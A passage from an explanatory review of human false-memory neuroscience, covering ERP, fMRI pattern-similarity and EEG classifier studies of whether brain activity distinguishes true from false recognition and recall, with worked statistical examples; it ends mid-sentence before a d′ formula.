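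The left parietal effect bears on two theories of false memory. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store the general meaning of a list separately from its exact words, and a lure feels familiar because it matches that meaning. Cadavid and Beato take this to predict an early frontal effect for false recognition but no left parietal effect. According to the activation-monitoring account, the theme word comes to mind during study and becomes linked to the study session, so people later seem to recollect it. This account predicts a left parietal effect for both true and false recognition.

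### Blocked and mixed tests

The order of the test words can change whether scalp potentials differ between studied words and related lures. Johnson, Nolde and colleagues (1997), in *The Similarity of Brain Activity Associated with True and False Recognition Memory*, had 18 people listen to 24 lists of ten words. The test contained 72 studied words, 24 theme words and 48 words from lists they had not heard. Nine participants saw the test words in blocks of 12 of a single kind, as in the 1996 PET study, and the other nine saw the three kinds mixed together.

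Both groups accepted studied words and lures at similar rates (66% and 67% in the blocked test, 61% and 70% in the mixed test). At one pair of frontal electrodes, between 775 and 1,500 ms, the blocked group averaged 3.51 µV for true recognition and 0.68 µV for false recognition, while the mixed group averaged 0.76 and 0.36 µV. Across all the main electrodes, the difference between true and false recognition was reliable in the blocked group but not in the mixed group.

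Johnson and colleagues attribute this to what people look for in their memories. In a mixed test, people can use familiarity to quickly separate list-related words from unrelated ones. In a block of only lures or only studied words, every word feels about equally familiar, so people look for other details, such as how the word sounded. True memories contain more of these details, and searching for them may itself produce brain activity.

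On this account, the 1996 PET result might partly reflect how participants searched their memories, as well as what they had stored. The later fMRI experiment fits this explanation, since it mixed its test words and found no region more active for true recognition.

Another possible source of the PET result is the lures that participants correctly rejected. PET adds up blood flow over a whole block, so the scans for lures included these rejections as well as false recognitions. Johnson and colleagues examined an electrode near the region that had differed in the PET study. In the blocked test, the rejected lures stood out there, while falsely recognised lures did not differ reliably from studied words. Johnson and colleagues call this finding tentative, because it relies on few trials and the relevant comparisons narrowly missed significance.

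The evidence that test order has an effect is also modest. In a direct test, the pattern of true-false differences changed with test order in the response up to 775 ms. For the later part of the response, Johnson and colleagues report a reliable difference in one group and none in the other. This is weaker evidence, because two groups of nine can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold by chance.

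### Why word-list experiments disagree

Test order cannot be the whole explanation, because experiments with mixed tests also disagree, and the results of two of them are far apart. In their review, Pérez-Mata and Diges found inconsistent results for all three old/new effects.

Chen, Voss and Guo (2012), in *Event-related brain potentials that distinguish false memory*, tested memory almost immediately after study. Their 21 participants completed 96 rounds of reading five related words, counting backwards for three seconds and taking a short test. They judged that they had studied 87% of studied words, 55% of theme words and 3% of unrelated words. From 500 to 700 ms, true recognition produced a more positive voltage than false recognition at every group of electrodes in the analysis. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants retrieved sensory details, perhaps including the colour of the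 words, that only studied words could provide.

Cadavid and Beato found no such difference. Their participants listened to 16 lists of six words and then took one long test on a screen. They reported having heard 65% of studied words, 39% of lures and 11% of new words. Among the 82 people in the ERP analysis, true and false recognition did not differ reliably in any of the three effects. Cadavid and Beato concluded that people falsely recollect lures, as the activation-monitoring account predicts.

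Differences in the strength of the true memories could explain much of the conflict. Chen's participants had read the words seconds earlier, in coloured print meant to make them more distinctive. Cadavid and Beato's participants had to remember 96 words, all heard in the same male voice. If people retain little detail about a studied word, remembering it may produce scalp potentials much like those for remembering a lure.

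The change from hearing to reading could also have weakened sensory reactivation in Cadavid and Beato's experiment. However, Pérez-Mata and Diges describe an experiment with a visual test in which whether people had seen or heard the study items made no detectable difference to the left parietal response.

Cadavid and Beato attribute earlier disagreements partly to the choice of lures. A standard list has only one theme word, so some researchers obtain more lures by leaving other words off the study list. These words may have weaker or unknown links to the rest of the list, so they may produce a different kind of false memory. To avoid this, Cadavid and Beato built lists that each pointed to three theme words. But Chen and colleagues also used only true theme words, so the choice of lures does not explain why these two experiments disagree.

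The timing of answers may contribute to the later differences. Chen's participants pressed a key after 606 ms on average for true recognition and 655 ms for false recognition, so brain activity after about 600 ms overlaps with making the response. Cadavid and Beato's participants waited for a signal before answering.

In a 2001 experiment by Tim Curran and colleagues, the left parietal response was larger for true than for false recognition only among people who performed poorly on the memory test. If better memory simply meant recollecting more detail, one would expect to see this difference among people who performed well instead.

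Cadavid and Beato's null result also does not rule out a real difference. The left parietal response was 0.13 µV larger for true recognition than for false. The 95% confidence intervals they report for other comparisons of this response extend about 0.3 to 0.4 µV on either side of the estimate. If the interval for the true-false difference were similarly wide, the data would be compatible with a difference of 0.4 µV, which is most of the 0.58 µV old/new effect for true recognition.

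### How the baseline changes the answer

An old/new effect is always a difference from some baseline, and researchers have used two. One is new words that people correctly reject. The other is lures that people correctly reject. Cadavid and Beato measured both, so their average voltages (in µV) show what each choice does:

| Effect | True recognition | False recognition | Rejected lures | Rejected new words |
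|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early frontal | −1.34 | −1.46 | −1.49 | −1.95 |
| Left parietal | 2.02 | 1.89 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Late right frontal | 1.98 | 2.04 | 1.11 | 0.53 |

With new words as the baseline, false recognition has a reliable left parietal effect of 0.45 µV, which suggests that people recollect false details. With rejected lures as the baseline, the effect in the same recordings falls to 0.28 µV and is no longer reliable (p = 0.27), while true recognition still has a reliable effect of 0.41 µV. A researcher using this second baseline could report that only true memories involve recollection.

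The early frontal effect for false recognition falls from 0.49 to 0.03 µV when rejected lures are the baseline. This response seems to depend on whether a word is related to the lists, and hardly at all on whether the person accepts it. The late right frontal effect is reliable with either baseline. It is much larger for words people call "old" than for words they call "new", so it is of little use for judging whether their answers are true.

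Chen and colleagues argue for using rejected lures as the baseline, because they are related to the studied list in the same way as accepted lures. In their experiment, unrelated words stood out from the rest of the test and produced a large response. At 600–700 ms, the parietal voltage was 1.72 µV more positive for rejected unrelated words than for correctly recognized studied words, so using the unrelated words as the baseline would have reversed the usual old/new effect.

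Rejected lures are also an imperfect baseline. People sometimes reject a lure by recollecting the words that were on the list, so the baseline may include brain activity from recollection. Chen's participants also took 769 ms on average to reject lures, compared with 608 ms for unrelated words.

Comparing true with false recognition directly avoids this problem, because any shared baseline cancels out. In Cadavid and Beato's data, the left parietal difference between true and false recognition is 0.13 µV regardless of the baseline. Finding a reliable effect for true recognition and an unreliable one for false recognition does not show that the two effects differ.

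### What the averages require

All these differences are small compared with the brain's other electrical activity. Cadavid and Beato's old/new effects were mostly around half a microvolt, while they discarded recordings only when the voltage went beyond 80 µV in either direction. Averaging across trials reduces the noise because random activity tends to cancel out, but the noise falls only with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many.

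Each participant produces few false recognitions to analyse. Chen's participants had an average of 40 usable ones each, and some had only 15. Johnson and colleagues tested 24 theme words, and participants falsely recognised about two thirds of them, or roughly 16 per person. Cadavid and Beato's participants falsely recognised about 19 of 48 lures.

Suppose the noise on a single trial has a standard deviation of 10 µV. Averaging 19 trials would reduce it to 2.3 µV, which is several times larger than a half-microvolt effect. Also averaging over 82 people would reduce it to about 0.25 µV, if everyone had the same underlying response. An effect that is clear in the group average may therefore be undetectable in almost every participant.

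An average can also hide differences between memories. A left parietal effect of half the usual size could mean that every false memory involves a little recollection, or that half of them involve as much recollection as a true memory and the rest involve none.

Noise mostly hides the difference on any single word. Even the gap at the frontal electrodes in Johnson's blocked test was only 2.83 µV. Assuming 10 µV of noise and two bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would sort only about 56% of single words correctly. Classifiers for single EEG trials are meant to improve on this by combining many electrodes and moments in time.

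## Brain activity patterns that predict which items are falsely remembered

Experiments on average activity measure how strongly a brain region responds. But two words can produce the same average response in a region and still activate its voxels in different patterns. To compare these patterns, researchers represent the response to each item as a vector with one number per voxel. They then measure how similar the vectors for two items are, which is called pattern similarity.

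The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For two patterns x and y over the same voxels,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the activity of voxel i and x̄ is the average over all the voxels. The result is 1 if the patterns rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. A hypothetical region with four voxels shows how it works:

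| Pattern | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Correlation with "sleep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "sleep" | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Words related to sleep | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Words related to chairs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 |

For "sleep", the differences from the average are 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. For the related words they are 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Multiplying these voxel by voxel and adding the results gives 3. The squared differences add up to 5 for each pattern, so r = 3/√(5 × 5) = 0.6. All three patterns have an average of 2.5, so comparing average activity would show no difference between them.

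### Overlap between a list and its theme word

*Semantic representations in the temporal pole predict false memories* (Chadwick, Anjum and colleagues, 2016) used pattern similarity to study why some word lists produce more false memories than others. In some computational models of word meaning, the temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe, represents words with similar meanings by similar activity patterns. If so, a list should produce more false memories when the patterns for its words closely resemble the pattern for the missing theme word.

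Eighteen people first took an ordinary memory test on 40 lists of four words. An average of 65 days later, they lay in a scanner and saw every list word and theme word four times. They had no memory task in the scanner, and only judged whether each word was more "manmade" or more "natural". The analysis then had three steps:

1. For each list, estimate one pattern for the theme word and one for the four list words combined.
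2. Correlate the two patterns, and subtract the theme word's average correlation with the other lists. The result is the list's overlap score.
3. Correlate the 40 overlap scores with the published false recognition rates for these lists, which came from other people in earlier experiments.

Chadwick and colleagues repeated this in a small sphere of voxels around every point in the brain. Only in the left temporal pole did overlap scores rise reliably with the published false recognition rates. To estimate the strength of this relationship without bias, they measured each person's overlap in voxels chosen using the other 17 people's scans. The correlation was 0.40, so overlap accounted for about 16% of the variation between lists. The participants' own errors on the memory test correlated with the published rates at about 0.5. The scans therefore predicted those rates almost as well as the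 memory test did, although participants weren't trying to remember anything in the scanner.

The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for how common the words were, how similar their spellings were and how participants had sorted them into "manmade" and "natural".

They also tested whether a person's scan predicted that person's own errors. For each participant, they coded the 40 theme words as ones and zeros, with a one for each word the participant had confidently called "old". They correlated the participant's overlap scores with this list, and then with everyone else's errors. Both analyses controlled for the published rates, to remove what everyone's lists have in common. People's overlap scores predicted their own errors better than they predicted other people's errors (one-tailed p = 0.004). Chadwick told Scientific American that the code for meaning "for the most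 part is shared", with slight individual variations that lead to different errors.

This individual effect, which is what the scan adds to the published rates, is small. The average correlation between a person's overlap scores and their own errors was below 0.15. If a person accepted half of the theme words, a correlation of 0.15 would give an AUC of about 0.59 for predicting which ones they accepted.

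Pérez-Mata and Diges point out that the evidence is only correlational. They describe three experiments in which researchers passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the left anterior temporal lobe, which includes the temporal pole. One type of stimulation substantially reduced false memories. This supports the idea that the region contributes to the errors, although current applied to the scalp also spreads to neighbouring areas.

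### Predicting an error and detecting one

The neuroscience blogger Deric Bownds, in *Predicting false memories with fMRI* (2016), wondered whether further work like Chadwick's might let us scan an eyewitness to judge whether their testimony is likely to be correct. But Chadwick and colleagues measured how people represent the meanings of words, a fairly stable property of the person, rather than a memory.

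Suppose two people have identical brain activity patterns for *sleep* and for *bed*, *rest* and *tired*. One hears a list that includes *sleep*, the other hears the list without it, and both later say they heard *sleep*. Their overlap scores are the same, although one memory is true and the other is false. The score predicts that people who did not hear the word are likely to falsely remember it, but contains no information about who heard it.

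High overlap can still be a reason to doubt an "old" answer. In a hypothetical experiment, half of the participants hear the theme word of each list. For a list with high overlap, 90% of those who heard the theme word call it "old", and so do 80% of those who did not. For a list with low overlap, the figures are 80% and 40%. An "old" answer is then correct 53% of the time for the high-overlap list (90/170) and 67% of the time for the low-overlap list (80/120). But this is a difference between the lists, and a researcher could learn it from a table of error rates.

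Even this use works only if overlap raises false recognition more than true recognition. Chadwick and colleagues found that people also had better memory for the studied words from lists with greater overlap (p = 0.01). They regard false memories as a drawback of a system that usually helps people remember.

### Matching a test word with everything studied

Judging whether a particular memory is true requires recording brain activity while the person is remembering. In *Neural Global Pattern Similarity Underlies True and False Memories*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2016) scanned 35 students during both study and test. They based the experiment on global matching models, theories in which an item feels more familiar the greater its total similarity to everything in memory. Earlier studies, including *Global Neural Pattern Similarity as a Common Basis for Categorization* (Davis, Xue and colleagues,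 2014), had related memory to the similarity among activity patterns recorded during study, but had not compared those patterns with patterns recorded during the memory test.

The students read 72 words from nine lists, then rated 108 words from "definitely new" to "definitely old". The test had equal numbers of studied words, related lures and unrelated words. The students called 90% of the studied words "old", as well as 46% of the related lures and 11% of the unrelated words. The false memory rate was lower than usual, perhaps partly because the researchers had warned the students about the lures.

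For each test word i, Ye and colleagues calculated an overall match:

match(i) = (1/72) × Σ z(Rᵢ, Eⱼ)

Rᵢ is the pattern for the test word and Eⱼ is the pattern recorded while the student studied word j. The function z correlates the two patterns and applies a standard transformation that makes correlations suitable for averaging. The sum runs over all 72 studied words.

In left frontal and parietal areas, the match was higher for studied words that students called "old" than for unrelated words that they called "new". It was also higher for lures that they accepted than for lures that they rejected. In the left inferior parietal lobule, lures closer in meaning to the studied words had a higher match, which partly explained why the students rated them as more familiar.

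In visual areas, the match was also higher for true recognition than for rejected unrelated words, but it did not differ reliably between accepted and rejected lures. In one right-hand visual area, it was higher for true than for false recognition (p = 0.014). The overall pattern was as follows:

| Area | Higher for accepted than rejected lures? | Higher for true than false recognition? |
|---|---|---|
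| Left frontal and parietal | Yes | No reliable difference |
| Right lateral occipital (visual) | No reliable difference | Yes |

The visual result fits the evidence for greater average activity in visual cortex during true recognition, but the p value for this region is probably too low. Ye and colleagues chose the region because its match was high for true recognition, which biases the later comparison with false recognition. They also searched the whole brain for a difference between true and false recognition, which avoids this problem, and found one in early visual cortex.

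The difference is also small for a single word. Across the 35 students, the average difference in the right-hand region was about 0.44 times its standard deviation, and each student's average came from roughly 32 true recognitions and 17 false ones. If most of the variation between students came from noise on single trials, the difference for single words would be about 0.13 standard deviations, and the best cut-off would sort only about 53% of words correctly.

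### Why a high match cannot certify a memory

A word can reach the same overall match in two ways. A studied word matches its own earlier pattern well and the other words on its list weakly. A theme word has no earlier pattern of its own, but it may be moderately similar to every word on the list. With hypothetical similarities to the eight studied words of one list, the totals could be identical:

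| Test word | Similarity to the eight studied words | Sum | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied word | 0.50 once, 0.10 seven times | 1.20 | 0.132 |
| Unstudied theme word | 0.15 eight times | 1.20 | 0.027 |
| Unrelated word | 0.02 eight times | 0.16 | 0.000 |

A person who relies on the sum would be equally confident about the first two words, and so would a researcher who reads the same sum from a brain scan. A high match is good evidence that the word is related to what the person studied, but it doesn't show whether the person studied that exact word, because that information is lost in the addition.

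Some global matching models solve this problem by cubing each similarity before adding. Cubing shrinks small numbers much more than large ones, so one exact match counts for more than many partial ones. In the example, the studied word then scores about five times as high as the theme word. Ye and colleagues tried this on the brain patterns, but their results hardly changed. They think this is because fMRI is noisy, so the measured similarities are all low and close together. If a word's pattern at test barely resembles its own pattern from study, there is no strong match for cubing to amplify.

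This also makes the difference in visual cortex harder to interpret. A studied word's match with itself is at most one of the 72 terms in the average. The higher visual match during true recognition may therefore reflect a general similarity to how the brain responded while participants read the lists, rather than a record of that particular word.

People may be able to use a conflict between the two kinds of match to catch memory errors. Ye and colleagues found that activity in the left prefrontal cortex was higher when a lure's parietal match exceeded its visual match, and they suggest that the mismatch triggers monitoring. However, prefrontal activity was about the same for lures that students accepted and lures that they rejected. If this activity reflects monitoring, the monitoring did not reliably catch the students' errors.

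### Hearing the words instead of reading them

If the visual match helps people reject lures, they should accept more lures when it is unavailable. *Multiple interactive memory representations underlie the induction of false memory* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having some people hear the study lists and others read them. In a first experiment with 118 people and no brain scanning, those who heard the lists and then took a written test accepted 59% of lures, compared with 42–44% for the other three combinations of spoken and written lists and tests.

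Zhu and colleagues then scanned 59 new participants who all took a written test, 30 after hearing the lists and 29 after reading them. In both groups, the overall match in a left frontal area was higher for true and false recognition alike. In several visual areas, the match was related to true recognition only in the group that read the lists, and neither group had a higher match there for accepted lures than for rejected ones. The group that heard the lists also had a weaker prefrontal response to lures, which fits the idea that monitoring depends on a mismatch between frontal and visual signals.

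But a mismatch between hearing and reading cannot fully explain the effect, because people who read the lists and then heard the test words did not make more errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing words also makes people process their meaning more. In the group that heard the lists, words from the same list had more similar activity patterns in the temporal pole during study. Across all 59 participants, those with greater similarity in the right temporal pole accepted more lures (r = 0.35), but their true recognition rates did not differ.

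The evidence for this second explanation is weaker. The difference between the groups was greatest in a part of the temporal lobe that processes sound, and extended into the temporal pole. Some of the similarity could therefore come from hearing every word in the same voice. The correlation also combines two groups that differed in both temporal pole similarity and error rate, so it may partly reflect those group differences.

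The sensory trace of a heard word may be in auditory cortex. *Age Effects on Neural Discriminability and Monitoring Process During Memory Retrieval* (2022) used spoken lists and a written test. It found that patterns in primary auditory cortex distinguished studied words from lures in young adults but not in older adults. A detector would therefore need to use different brain areas depending on how a person encountered the material.

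Repeated study can change both meaning-related and sensory brain patterns. In *Dynamic changes in neural representations underlie the repetition effect on false memory* (2022), Shao, Chen and colleagues scanned 32 people who read each list three times and took a test the next day. With repetition, the patterns for individual words became more distinctive at the back of the visual cortex, and the patterns for related words overlapped less in the left temporal pole. People with larger changes in either pattern had fewer false memories. People can therefore become less likely to falsely remember the same lure as they learn the list better, and a fixed error rate for each list would not account for this change.

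### Classifiers for studied items and lures

Researchers can also train a classifier to find the differences in brain activity patterns that best separate studied items from lures. In 2019, Bowman and colleagues did this with younger and older adults. Classifiers using activity in occipital cortex could separate the items, but their accuracy depended on how similar the items were.

If a person has studied a picture of a dog, a lure showing a cat differs in both appearance and name, while a lure showing another dog differs only in appearance. When lures differed in both ways, activity patterns throughout the later visual areas could distinguish them from studied items. When lures differed only in appearance, only patterns in the middle occipital cortex could. The classifier could therefore use patterns from the fewest areas when lures closely resembled studied items, which is also when people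 are most likely to need help telling them apart.

People whose middle occipital patterns separated the items better were better at telling them apart on the memory test. But in the older adults, better separation further along the visual pathway was associated with worse memory. So a good classification score in one of these areas does not always mean that a person's memory is accurate.

The classifiers separated studied items from lures, which is easier than separating true recognition from false. Correctly labeling a lure that the person also rejected adds nothing to the person's answer. To detect false memories, a classifier must correctly label the lures that people accept, and accuracy over all lures does not show whether it does.

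Also in 2019, Lee and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a lure when activity in the angular gyrus, a part of the parietal cortex, resembled the pattern for the lure's general category. They were more likely to reject it when the activity resembled the pattern for the particular item they had studied. A good memory of the original picture can therefore help a person notice that the new one is different. For a detector, this means strong reactivation of a studied item can accompany a correct "new" answer as well as a correct "old" one.

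Reactivation in visual cortex can also accompany false memories. In 2021, Chamberlain and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data, this time measuring how closely the activity pattern for each lure matched the pattern for an individual studied item. Among the older adults, a closer match in visual cortex was associated with more false memories. A lure that looks enough like a studied picture can produce some of the same visual activity, so even a match in visual cortex does not prove that the person has seen the item.

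## Predicting single false recalls from electrical recordings

In a recognition test, the brain responds to an item on a screen. In free recall, people try to recall a list of words they studied without seeing any test items, and some of the words they say are intrusions, which were not on the list. Researchers can record brain activity just before each spoken word and use it to predict whether the word will be correct. People prepare to speak before both correct recalls and intrusions, so this preparation should not by itself distinguish them.

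Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania has predicted single false recalls from electrical recordings in two large studies, one with implanted electrodes and one with scalp EEG.

### Activity in the hippocampus before a word

*Hippocampal activity predicts contextual misattribution of false memories* (Herz, Bukala and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings from epilepsy patients at eight hospitals. The patients saw a list of 12 or 15 unrelated nouns, did arithmetic for 20 seconds, and then had 30 seconds to say as many words from that list as they could. In another version, each list had four words from each of three categories, such as flowers, insects and fruits. The hippocampal analysis included 101 patients who saw unrelated words and 54 who saw categorised words.

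The researchers measured power, the strength of the electrical signal at each frequency, from 600 to 100 milliseconds before each word. They concentrated on these bands:

- High-frequency activity (44–100 cycles per second, or Hz) rises in many brain regions during many kinds of task, so some researchers regard it as a general marker of brain activation.
- Low-frequency activity (6–18 Hz) usually falls when people remember something successfully.

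In both versions of the task, high-frequency activity was higher before correct recalls than before intrusions (z = 6.46 for unrelated lists and 5.79 for categorised ones). Low-frequency activity was lower before correct recalls with unrelated lists (z = 2.70), but not reliably so with categorised lists (z = 1.04). Activity before intrusions was generally between the levels seen before correct recalls and those seen in silent periods when patients were still searching their memory.

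Long and colleagues (2017) also found the high-frequency difference in an earlier study of the hippocampus. But most scanning experiments have found no hippocampal difference between true and false recognition, perhaps because recall and recognition are different tasks. The electrical difference also lasted less than a second, which makes it hard for fMRI to detect.

The z values are large mainly because the analysis covered thousands of recalls. In the supplement, Herz and colleagues report a high-frequency difference of 0.05 standard deviations for unrelated lists and 0.07 for categorised ones. These are standard deviations of power at a single electrode, frequency and moment. Averaging over the whole band and half a second removes some of the noise and makes the difference somewhat easier to detect, but it is still small for a single word.

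### Words from earlier lists and words from nowhere

An intrusion is either an earlier-list intrusion, which is a word the patient saw on a previous list in the same experiment, or an outside intrusion, which is a word that was on none of the lists. In *How the Hippocampus Distinguishes True and False Memories*, a university news article about the study, Moser gives an everyday example of remembering something from the wrong occasion. A person who usually eats eggs for breakfast has cereal one day, at the usual table and time, and later remembers having eaten eggs.

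Earlier-list intrusions are a difficult case for the sensory reactivation hypothesis. The patient did see the word, on the same screen and in the same room, and is wrong only about which list it was on. A sensory trace of seeing the word would be genuine, so it could not reveal the error.

Herz and colleagues predicted that the hippocampus would respond to context, meaning the time and circumstances in which the patient learned a word. An earlier-list intrusion shares more context with the current list than an outside word does, so hippocampal activity before the intrusion should be more like activity before a correct recall. They tested this in 65 patients who made at least five intrusions of each type on lists of unrelated words.

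Low-frequency activity matched the prediction. It was higher before outside intrusions than before correct recalls (z = 3.48) or earlier-list intrusions (z = 2.18), and did not differ reliably between earlier-list intrusions and correct recalls (z = 0.84). High-frequency activity was lower before both types of intrusion than before correct recalls, and did not differ reliably between the two types.

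With categorised lists, an intrusion can also match the current list in meaning, as when a patient who has studied some flowers names a flower that was not on the list. Low-frequency activity was lowest before intrusions that shared both kinds of context, meaning that they came from an earlier list and belonged to a current category. It was higher before intrusions that shared only one kind. Only 24 of the 484 intrusions that the researchers classified shared neither, which was too few to analyse.

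Low-frequency activity did not distinguish correct recalls from the intrusions that shared both kinds of context, so it is least useful for detecting the most plausible errors. High-frequency activity is the better candidate for a detector because it differed between intrusions and correct recalls by about the same amount, whatever the source of the intrusion.

### Separating rhythms from the background

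A single change in the brain could produce both the high-frequency and the low-frequency differences. In the brain's electrical signals, background power falls smoothly as frequency rises. If this decline became less steep before a correct recall, power would fall at low frequencies and rise at high ones, even if no brain rhythm had changed.

Herz and colleagues therefore estimated the background and subtracted it, leaving only the oscillations, the rhythms that stand out above the background. The background's slope and height did not differ reliably between correct recalls and intrusions, but the oscillations did, in the same directions as before.

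But this analysis changes the result for earlier-list intrusions. With unrelated lists, the comparisons with correct recalls were as follows:

| Type of intrusion | High-frequency activity | Low-frequency activity | Low-frequency oscillations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier-list | Lower (z = 6.33) | No reliable difference (z = 0.84) | Higher (z = 2.37) |
| Outside | Lower (z = 4.13) | Higher (z = 3.48) | Higher (z = 3.08) |

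Low-frequency oscillations were higher before both types of intrusion than before correct recalls, so whether low-frequency activity can separate earlier-list intrusions from correct recalls depends on how researchers measure it. Herz and colleagues interpret both analyses as showing the same graded effect of context. The oscillations from unrelated lists are weaker evidence for this effect, because both types of intrusion could differ from correct recalls without differing from each other.

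### Whether the signal is only confidence

Intrusions tend to come later in the recall period than correct words, and earlier research found that people are less confident in words they recall later. The hippocampal signal might therefore reflect low confidence, or how far the patient has got in recalling the list.

To test this, Herz and colleagues added output position, a word's place in the sequence of recalled words, to their statistical model. The results hardly changed. For unrelated lists, the high-frequency difference was 0.051 standard deviations both with and without output position. They concluded that confidence was unlikely to explain the effect.

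This is good evidence that recall order does not explain the hippocampal difference, but weaker evidence that confidence does not. Output position is only a rough substitute for confidence, since a patient may be certain of the fifth word they say or may be guessing. If patients were less sure of an intrusion than of a correct word in the same position, the model would not remove that difference in confidence. Asking patients to rate their confidence after each word would test this more directly.

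The signal could also reflect a brief lapse of attention. A long-lasting state such as fatigue or sustained inattention is unlikely because the differences were short. The high-frequency difference appeared 650 milliseconds before the patient spoke and disappeared as speech began, and the low-frequency difference lasted from 450 milliseconds before speech until 150 milliseconds after it.

DeHaan, Ezzyat and colleagues (2025) tested how specific such signals are to memory by training classifiers on one task and testing them on another (*Neural components underlying successful free recall are specific to episodic memory*). The classifiers transferred between arithmetic and memory retrieval, but not between arithmetic and studying the words. The researchers concluded that no single general factor explains the signals in all these tasks. But the transfer between arithmetic and retrieval suggests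 that a classifier applied to brain activity before a recall may partly measure how well the person's mind is working at that moment.

### Classifying single recalls in patients

Herz and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the type of each recall from the power at 46 frequencies at each recording site, using electrodes throughout the brain instead of only those in the hippocampus. They trained separate classifiers for each patient because electrode positions differ between patients. They used all but one of a patient's sessions for training and the remaining session for testing, so that a classifier could not succeed by learning the peculiarities of one day's recording.

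Each classifier had to separate one type of recall from all the others:

| Lists | Recall type to detect | Patients | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Correct | 112 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated | Earlier-list intrusion | 60 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated | Outside intrusion | 56 | 0.54 |
| Categorised | Correct | 25 | 0.59 |
| Categorised | Earlier-list intrusion from a current category | 21 | 0.57 |
| Categorised | Earlier-list intrusion from another category | 13 | 0.62 |
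| Categorised | Outside intrusion from a current category | 17 | 0.54 |

All of these averages except the last were reliably above 0.5. The highest, 0.62, comes from 13 patients and is for intrusions that fit none of the categories the patient had just studied.

The classifiers did significantly better than chance for 23 of 112 patients (21%) with unrelated lists and 8 of 25 (32%) with categorised lists. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the classifiers detected something real in some patients. For most patients, the researchers could not show that the classifier was better than guessing.

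A shortage of data may be part of the problem. Patients in the hippocampal analysis of unrelated lists averaged 33 usable correct recalls and 24 usable intrusions. A patient with 100 recording sites would provide 4,600 numbers for each recall, but fewer than 60 recalls for training.

Herz and colleagues controlled for output position in the hippocampal analysis but describe no such control for the classifiers. A classifier could therefore have gained some of its accuracy by detecting that a recall came late in the sequence.

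### Twenty-four sessions of scalp recordings

In *EEG decoders track memory dynamics*, Li, Pazdera and Kahana (2024) dealt with both the shortage of data and the problem of timing. They had 98 healthy young adults each attend 24 laboratory sessions. In every session, participants studied 24 lists of 24 words. After each list, they did arithmetic for 24 seconds and then had 75 seconds to recall the words aloud. The dataset contains nearly half a million recalls, around 5,000 per person.

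Li and colleagues analyzed data from 88 participants. They had decided beforehand to include only people who recalled between 15% and 85% of the words in at least ten sessions, so that each person would have enough successes and failures.

Li and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression classifier for each person, using power at 29 frequencies from each scalp electrode in the half second before a word. They tested the classifiers on whole sessions left out of training. The classifiers separated correct recalls from intrusions with an average AUC of 0.59, and 64 of the 88 participants had a significant classifier. When the researchers matched the training recalls for time, the AUC was 0.57 and 48 participants had a significant classifier.

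As in the hippocampus, high-frequency activity at the scalp was higher before correct recalls. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had distinguished correct recalls from intrusions without implanted electrodes. Muscles also produce high-frequency signals, so the researchers left out electrodes near the face and neck to reduce interference.

Muscle activity from speaking the previous word could also have contributed. Li and colleagues excluded recalls that began within one second of the start of the previous recall, while Herz and colleagues excluded those within three seconds. If correct words tend to come sooner after the previous word than intrusions do, more of this muscle activity could remain in the half second before a correct word.

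Low-frequency activity at the scalp helped to separate correct recalls from earlier-list intrusions, but not from words that were on none of the lists. The hippocampal study found the opposite pattern, except in the analysis of oscillations alone. The two results can both be true, because scalp EEG misses hippocampal activity. But the scalp result does not support using low-frequency activity as a general measure of how well a memory's context matches the current list.

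The scalp classifiers also could not reliably distinguish the two types of intrusion (AUC 0.51). On average, they provided almost no information about where a wrong word had come from, although they provided some about whether a word was wrong.

### Why recall time has to be matched

People make more of their errors late in the 75-second recall period, and their EEG also changes over that time, for instance as they tire. A classifier can therefore do better than chance by detecting how much time has passed, without detecting anything about the memory.

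As a hypothetical example, suppose a person recalls 160 correct words and makes 40 intrusions. The matching procedure keeps only some of them:

| Half of the recall period | Correct, all | Intrusions, all | Correct, kept | Intrusions, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Second | 40 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

Before matching, 75% of the correct recalls come from the first half, compared with 50% of the intrusions. A classifier that used only the time of recall, and gave every word in the first half a higher score than every word in the second, would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 0.63. This is higher than the average AUC of the EEG classifiers, even though the time of recall contains no information about any particular memory.

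Matching removes correct recalls from the first half and intrusions from the second half until both halves have four correct words for every intrusion. Two thirds of the correct recalls and two thirds of the intrusions then come from the first half, so the AUC for predicting intrusions from the half alone falls to 0.5. A classifier trained on these recalls therefore gains nothing by learning which half a recall came from.

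Li and colleagues matched recalls by time, using ten bins of 7.5 seconds each. This worked largely as intended. The classifiers' estimated probability that a recall was correct changed little over time with matching, whereas without it the estimate fell sharply between the early and middle parts of the recall period.

The drop in AUC from 0.59 to 0.57 only roughly measures time's contribution to the classifiers' performance. Matching left only 53% of the recalls for training, and a smaller training set can make a classifier worse. Li and colleagues matched only the training data and tested the classifiers on all the recalls in the held-out sessions, so any slight remaining response to time could have affected the matched classifiers' scores.

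The AUC of 0.57 is still the better estimate of how much the scalp EEG reveals about the memory itself. It is slightly below the AUC of about 0.59 for Roediger and McDermott's students when only their own confidence was used to judge which recognised words were true. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how little information the EEG carries. Li and colleagues point out that people usually believe their intrusions are correct. Without confidence ratings for each recall, though, we cannot tell how much the EEG would add to what people could report.

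### From an AUC to correct flags

To find out what an AUC of 0.57 means for someone who wants to flag false recalls, we can assume that the scores for correct recalls and intrusions follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It is related to the AUC by

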